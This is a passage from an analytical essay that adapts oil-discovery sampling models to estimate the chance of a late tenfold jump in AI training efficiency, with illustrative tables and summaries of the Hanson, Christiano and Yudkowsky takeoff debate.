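A new field can also bring a fresh stock of easy ideas. After penicillin, researchers could test one mould or soil sample after another for new antibiotics. *Big and Small* reports historian of science Derek de Solla Price's view that a field at its ceiling may die out, or may start growing exponentially again after a change of technology. Such a change is like opening a new oil play and, as with oil plays, nobody knows how many research fields remain unopened or whether the richest came first.

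*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, and that over the long run the improvement has generally outweighed the added difficulty. This describes the pace of progress well enough, but it is less informative about the size of individual finds, since a faster pace could come from many small ones.

An analyst could test whether the pool refills by listing the parts of each large idea and checking when they became available. If the pool were fixed, all the parts would have been available before the record began. If most of the later gains depend on parts that appeared after that, an estimate of the pool from early finds will miss those gains.

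### Ideas or markets

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay by Karthik Tadepalli in Asterisk, disputes the evidence for depletion. Bloom and colleagues infer the output of ideas from productivity growth. If researchers develop a better seed but farmers don't buy it, yields stagnate and the research looks unproductive.

Tadepalli relies on a study that counts patents directly. The average American firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by about 50 per cent since 1977, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the safe conclusion is only that the ratio has not fallen. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, have roughly tripled per dollar of research spending. The current version of the study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), also finds no systematic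 decline in patenting relative to research effort. Firms' growth has declined, however, after accounting for their patents. Tadepalli blames markets in which more productive firms fail to displace less productive ones.

This is a serious objection to using the whole economy as evidence that ideas run out, but it is weaker as evidence that ideas have stayed large, because patent counts don't measure the size of ideas. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) takes the rising number of patents, including breakthrough patents, as a sign that new ideas are small. A constant flow of ideas would be enough for steady growth if each raised productivity by a large proportion, but the flow has to keep rising if each adds little. Tadepalli also reports that the stock market now puts a lower value on the average patent, which could mean either that ideas are smaller or that markets are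 worse.

The market explanation mostly doesn't apply to AI training methods. An entrant in the NanoGPT speedrun doesn't have to sell anything, and the clock measures the gain directly. So Tadepalli's argument removes some outside support for depletion in AI, but it cannot explain why the contest's gains shrank after the 20th record.

### Shrinking finds without depletion

Marathon records suggest an explanation other than depletion. Slate Star Codex points out that the number of local marathons has grown from two in 1900 to more than 800 today, and the world's population has grown fivefold, yet the record has not fallen any faster. The best of many runs is harder to beat than the best of a few, even though runners do not use up a pool of fast times.

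*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models researchers as drawing new techniques from a probability distribution that does not deplete. Breakthroughs get rarer because the best technique so far keeps improving, though economists often cite the model in support of fishing out. Charles Jones shows that after K independent draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. Doubling the total number of draws therefore gives an even chance of a new record.

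The size of the record gains does depend on the distribution. The psychohistory essay uses a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Best so far | Average number of draws needed to beat it | Average gain when it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 0.19 |

The average draw is equally good throughout the table, but under the bell curve the gains shrink by three quarters from top to bottom. With an exponential tail, the gains would stay the same size and only the waits between them would lengthen. With a heavier Pareto tail, the gains would grow. A late large jump is therefore very unlikely under the bell curve but quite possible under the Pareto, even though neither pool is depleted.

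Distinguishing depletion from the record model requires data on all ideas, including those that never set a record. If researchers test old and new ideas on the same fixed baseline, depletion predicts that the new ones will give smaller improvements on average, while the record model predicts no difference. The comparison is imperfect because some methods work well only alongside others from the same period.

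The speedrun does not fit the simple record model very well either. The average gain stayed roughly level between the 21st and 91st records, as it would with an exponential tail on the logarithmic scale. But under the model, the waits between records should also have lengthened in proportion to all the work done so far. On METR's figures, total work grew more than fourfold between the 20th and 77th records, while the work needed for another 1 per cent gain stayed flat. Better tools may have hidden an increase in the work needed.

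The curve for a finite pool can flatten even if large discoveries are no easier to find than small ones. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) compares discovery to completing a set of collectible cards. If every item is equally hard to find, the share still missing shrinks exponentially, because more and more draws turn up repeats. New finds become rarer, but their average size doesn't fall, because large ideas are as likely as small ones to remain undiscovered. An analyst can check for this by plotting the success rate and the average size of finds separately, but calculating the success rate requires a record of failures.

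A limit on performance can also make good ideas look small. Suppose no method could train a certain model in under 60 seconds, and each new idea halves the time above that minimum. Starting from 120 seconds, the record falls to 90, then 75, then 67.5. The logarithmic gains are 0.29, 0.18 and 0.11, although each idea removed the same share of the avoidable time. Splitting Infinity's *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* argues that most technologies end this way. People improve a technique until it reaches a physical limit, then innovate elsewhere, and overall progress looks smooth because many such curves overlap.

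Dividing each gain by the distance left to the limit removes the effect of being close to it, but only if the limit is known. For matrix multiplication, the proof that OpenAI released in November 2026 shows that the limit is an exponent of exactly 9/4. Between 1991 and 2024 mathematicians covered only about 3 per cent of the distance from the 1990 exponent to that limit, so being close to it does not explain their small gains. The obstacle was probably the method they were all using. In the speedrun, the curve flattened at about a minute, but that was not the limit either, since the next two records were well below it.

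### How the assumptions compare

Most differences between ideas and oil fields make the sampling model overestimate the probability that no large find remains, but overlapping ideas and hard limits make the model underestimate it.

| Assumption | Oil | AI ideas | Model's estimate of the chance of a late large find if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger items come first | Holds well within a play, except for misjudged prospects | Doubtful: specialists struggle to pick winners, and some large ideas have to wait for tools | Too low |
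| The pool is finite | Certain | Plausible, but the pool may be vast compared with the search so far | Too low |
| Sizes are fixed | Mostly holds, once analysts correct early estimates | Fails: gains depend on computing power and on other methods | Too low if gains grow with scale, too high if ideas overlap |
| Nothing refills the pool | Holds | Fails: each find can become part of another | Too low if some additions are large, little changed if all are small |
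| All finds come from one pool | Holds within a well-drawn play | Doubtful: boundaries are vague and new fields open | Too low |
| Finds shrink because the large ones have gone | Likely in a mature play | Unproven: records, overlap and limits can produce the same curve | Too low if new draws have a heavy tail, too high near a limit |

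## Estimating the chance of a late large jump in AI progress

The sampling model alone would probably underestimate the chance of a late jump, but it can still supply part of a forecast. It covers the large methods that researchers have missed in the pool they are searching now, and the forecaster has to add the large methods in pools that nobody has opened. The procedure could be:

1. Define the jump exactly enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
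2. Choose how much further research the forecast covers.
3. Estimate how many such methods that research would find in the present pool.
4. Estimate how many it would find in new pools.
5. Add the two numbers and convert the total into a probability.
6. Change each input in turn to see which ones matter.
7. Convert the amount of research into dates.

### Defining the jump

This example defines a large jump as a single method that gives a tenfold compute-equivalent gain across a broad range of tasks. The gain must be broad because tenfold gains in particular domains already happen. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an analysis of techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. In that analysis, single techniques were often worth more than a fivefold gain in particular domains, and occasionally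 about a hundredfold.

The definition also has to specify the scale at which an advantage is measured. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, is less than tenfold in the smallest experiments but far more than tenfold in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of methods like this, whose advantage grows as developers use more computation. Without a fixed scale, a forecaster could count an old method as a late large find merely because its advantage had grown past tenfold.

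### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers have found half of the methods that give a 10 per cent gain. On the logarithmic scale these have a size of ln 1.1, or 0.095. A tenfold method has a size of ln 10, or 2.30, which is about 24 times larger. By the survival rule, the probability S that researchers have missed a given tenfold method is

S = (1/2)^(24^β)

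The forecaster then multiplies S by the number of tenfold methods that the pool held at the start. Nobody knows that number, so the example assumes three. It also assumes that researchers will do as much work again as they have done so far. A method they have missed so far has the same probability S of being missed again, so the expected number of tenfold finds from the present pool is 3 × S × (1 − S).

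If an average of 0.5 new pools open during the same amount of work, and each has a 20 per cent chance of yielding a tenfold method, new pools add 0.1 to the expected number of finds. If finds are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−expected number of finds).

| β | Chance that a given tenfold method is still unfound | Expected finds, present pool | Expected finds, new pools | Chance of at least one |
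|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 100 million | 0.0000002 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 57% |

At β = 1, the present pool contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Even if it had begun with a million tenfold methods, researchers would probably have found them all by now. But the tests of how well specialists pick winning ideas suggested a β well below 1, where the present pool does matter. Even then, at β = 0.5, raising total effort tenfold instead of twofold increases the expected number of finds only from 0.096 to 0.099, because the first doubling would find nearly everything that was left.

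The next table starts from the β = 0.5 row and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Lower chance | Higher chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 10% if β is 1 | 45% if β is 0.25 |
| Share of 10 per cent methods already found | 50% | 10% if 80% | 54% if 20% |
| Tenfold methods in the pool at the start | 3 | 10% if 0.3 | 34% if 10 |
| Expected tenfold finds from new pools | 0.1 | 10% if 0.01 | 67% if 1 |

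No single change brings the chance much below 10 per cent, because each leaves the other source of finds unchanged. Someone who thinks a late jump very unlikely has to argue both that the present pool has almost no large methods left and that new pools are rare or poor. With β at 1 and 0.01 expected finds from new pools, the chance falls to 1 per cent. The rate of new pools affects the chance most in this example, and a discovery record from the present pool gives no information about that rate.

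The past rate of large gains gives a rough check. Among the changes to language-model pretraining that Gundlach and colleagues measured between 2012 and 2023, only the Transformer gave more than a tenfold gain. If that rate of one find in eleven years continued, the chance of another within five years would be 37 per cent. Because this estimate is based on a single event, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 per cent to 92 per cent. The count also mixes finds from old and new pools, and it gives a rate per year, whereas the model uses a rate per unit of effort.

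### Many small finds in a short time

Twenty-four methods that each give a 10 per cent gain compound to a gain of about 9.8 times, almost the same as one tenfold method. This takes two years if researchers find one method a month, but less than a month if AI systems find one a day. At the faster rate, testers could in principle examine 24 intermediate systems, but they would have only a day for each.

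The creaming curve looks the same in both cases when plotted against effort. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that each improvement can need more work than the last while progress still accelerates in calendar time.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after enough papers the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before in one version of the model, and one and a half times as many in the other.

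| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Both versions give a flattening creaming curve when progress is plotted against papers, because each equal gain takes more work than the last. Over months, progress slows in the first version and speeds up in the second. It would stay steady if each gain needed twice as many papers as the one before, because that would exactly cancel the doubling of the workforce.

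Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If r is constant, the total logarithmic gain is r times the logarithm of total research. Once total research has grown tenfold, another hour of work therefore adds a tenth as much to that gain as it did before.

At r = 1.4, the tenth doubling takes about 86 times as much research as the first, which is severe flattening. Progress still accelerates because there are 512 times as many AI researchers by then, so the tenth doubling takes about a sixth of the time. No single large idea is involved, and Eth and Davidson say explicitly that their argument does not need one.

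The value 1.4 is their central estimate for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Their best guess for AI software as a whole is 1 to 4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. If AI systems did all the research, r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill warn that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise.

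The NanoGPT speedrun suggests a lower figure. Between the 20th and 77th records, the logarithmic gain was 0.76 while METR's estimate of total work grew more than fourfold, which implies an r of at most 0.55. This calculation leaves out the outside research that entrants drew on. If all the research behind the records, including that outside work, only doubled over the period, r was about 1.1.

A finite pool limits how long r can stay above 1. An analyst can look for that limit by plotting the total logarithmic gain against the logarithm of effort. The line is straight if r is constant and bends downwards if the pool is running out. Eth and Davidson accept that r must fall to zero near the physical limits of the hardware, but they see no good reason to think those limits lie just above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research.

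### Does faster search outrun diminishing returns?

Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, both at METR, have since worked with seven economists on a version of this question that does not assume full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or computing power. The answer depends on three quantities, whose product has to exceed 1:

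- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of AI capability
- the number of points of capability gained per unit of logarithmic efficiency

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The first quantity is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third is about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means one more point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

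For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. So the loop was too weak over that period to sustain itself. But it seems to be getting stronger, and Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

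In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration a very loose first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Computing power may be the most important of these obstacles. An oil company that hires a thousand more geologists without adding rigs drills no more wells. AI researchers similarly need computers to run the experiments that test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computers. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are good substitutes. In a second model, which allows for experiments getting larger as leading AI systems do, labour can hardly replace computing power. If the second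 model is right, AI labour would produce many more ideas to test without speeding up discovery much.

An acceleration may also be limited to the kinds of methods that AI is good at improving. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they make that stage free, the total cost of training only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the stage that AI cannot improve accounts for most of the cost. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking agents stall for a similar reason.

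This affects the last step of the forecasting procedure. The worked example covers a doubling of total research effort. If AI labour cuts the time that doubling takes from several years to several months, the 18 per cent chance of a tenfold find applies to those months, which would also bring many small finds in quick succession.

### When small ideas cause large jumps

Small ideas can cause a large jump in what AI systems can do. A wiki page on the term *Lumpiness* describes two ways that small insights can produce progress. Each insight may make the system slightly better, or most may make little visible difference until one supplies a missing part and the system suddenly improves a lot. A discovery record that measures each insight by its effect on training costs would look smooth in both cases.

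Reliability is a simple example. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 100 steps in a row and cannot recover from a mistake. If it fails 5 per cent of steps, it completes the task less than 1 per cent of the time. Halving the per-step failure rate raises its success rate to 8 per cent, a second halving raises it to 28 per cent, and a third to 53 per cent.

The feedback loop also has a threshold. An acceleration sustains itself if the product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate is even slightly above 1, and dies away if it is below. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, compares this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last but grows without further help if it is 1.001 times the size.

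A large idea can also fail to cause a sudden jump. At an estimated 6.5 points per unit, a tenfold gain is worth about 15 points on the capabilities index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. But developers get those points only if they train a new model with the method, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. They could instead use the gain to train an equally capable model for less money. And if the method works best with far more computation than anyone has, developers will get its benefits gradually as they add computers. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until training computation catches up.

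A tenfold find is therefore a poor proxy for a sudden rise in dangerous abilities. A forecaster who cares about those abilities should forecast them separately, for example by estimating the chance that a system reliably completes some hazardous task less than three months after the best available system almost always failed it.

### Three ways to fill in the inputs

Yudkowsky has argued about sudden jumps in AI for many years with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. None of them uses the sampling model, but their positions correspond to different values of its inputs.

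Hanson holds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, in AI as elsewhere, so he would expect few very large methods in any pool. Part of his evidence is that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field, the distribution is almost the same in most disciplines. He would expect a field with unusually large breakthroughs to stand out. He has conceded that every field would look alike, even if some had larger breakthroughs, if citations depended on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size.

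The page on *Lumpiness* raises another objection, that a heavily skewed distribution of citations may already count as lumpy. This seems right, and the AI records support it, since two changes account for most of the measured progress in pretraining. AI can therefore produce a jump even if it is no lumpier than other fields.

Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games and surpassed its predecessors, as evidence of lumpy progress. Hanson replied that one big gain should change the estimated distribution of gain sizes no more than one big earthquake would change that of earthquake sizes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. The two largest gains in the NanoGPT contest came one after the other, which is the kind of evidence Hanson described, although the contest is small and one of the gains may combine several ideas.

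Hanson's view also affects how urgent AI risk looks. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought in 2019 that it was too early to put much effort into the problem, partly because people would know more later. Waiting is safer if AI progress comes in small steps.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) as revisiting some of Hanson's arguments and adding others. Christiano expects a slightly worse version of any powerful AI system to come first, because many well-funded groups will be trying to build one. In the model's terms, heavy spending has already searched the present pool well. New pools do open, but he thinks a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and takes years to overtake it, so observers can see it coming. He does not rule out a sharp break. In one exchange he gave about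 a 30 per cent chance that the world economy will double within a single year before it has doubled over any four-year period.

One objection to Christiano's prediction is that it depends on where one draws the field's boundary. By the time of the Wright brothers, many people had worked on flight, but few of them on powered aeroplanes. After any surprise, one can say that the winning approach belonged to an uncrowded field. Petroleum analysts can be tempted to explain a surprising discovery in the same way, by assigning it to a new play, and so can anyone explaining the late fall in the matrix multiplication exponent.

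Yudkowsky puts most of the probability on new pools. His main evidence is that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by fairly small changes in design, yet only humans build nuclear plants and spacecraft. He infers that some small changes to a mind bring very large gains. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science. AI developers try to make every system as useful as possible, so he expects them to find partial versions of such a gain earlier. Yudkowsky replies that the step from chimpanzees to humans shows such changes exist, whatever evolution was selecting for.

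In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares describe the main disagreement as whether improvement will come from existing kinds of system moving further up their present curves or from new kinds on much steeper curves. This is close to the distinction between the present pool and new pools.

The table gives invented numbers that someone persuaded by each of the three might choose, assuming that research effort doubles, β is 0.5 and half of the 10 per cent methods have already been found. None of the three has endorsed these numbers.

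| Persuaded by | Tenfold methods in the present pool at the start | Expected tenfold finds from new pools | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 0.3 | 0.02 | 3% |
| Christiano | 1 | 0.05 | 8% |
| Yudkowsky | 1 | 1 | 64% |

Nearly all of the difference between the last two rows comes from new pools, so better estimates of β or of the present pool would do little to show which row is closer to the truth. It would be more useful to list the occasions in the past few decades when AI researchers began to explore a new kind of method, including those that led nowhere, and count how many produced a tenfold gain and how much work each gain took.
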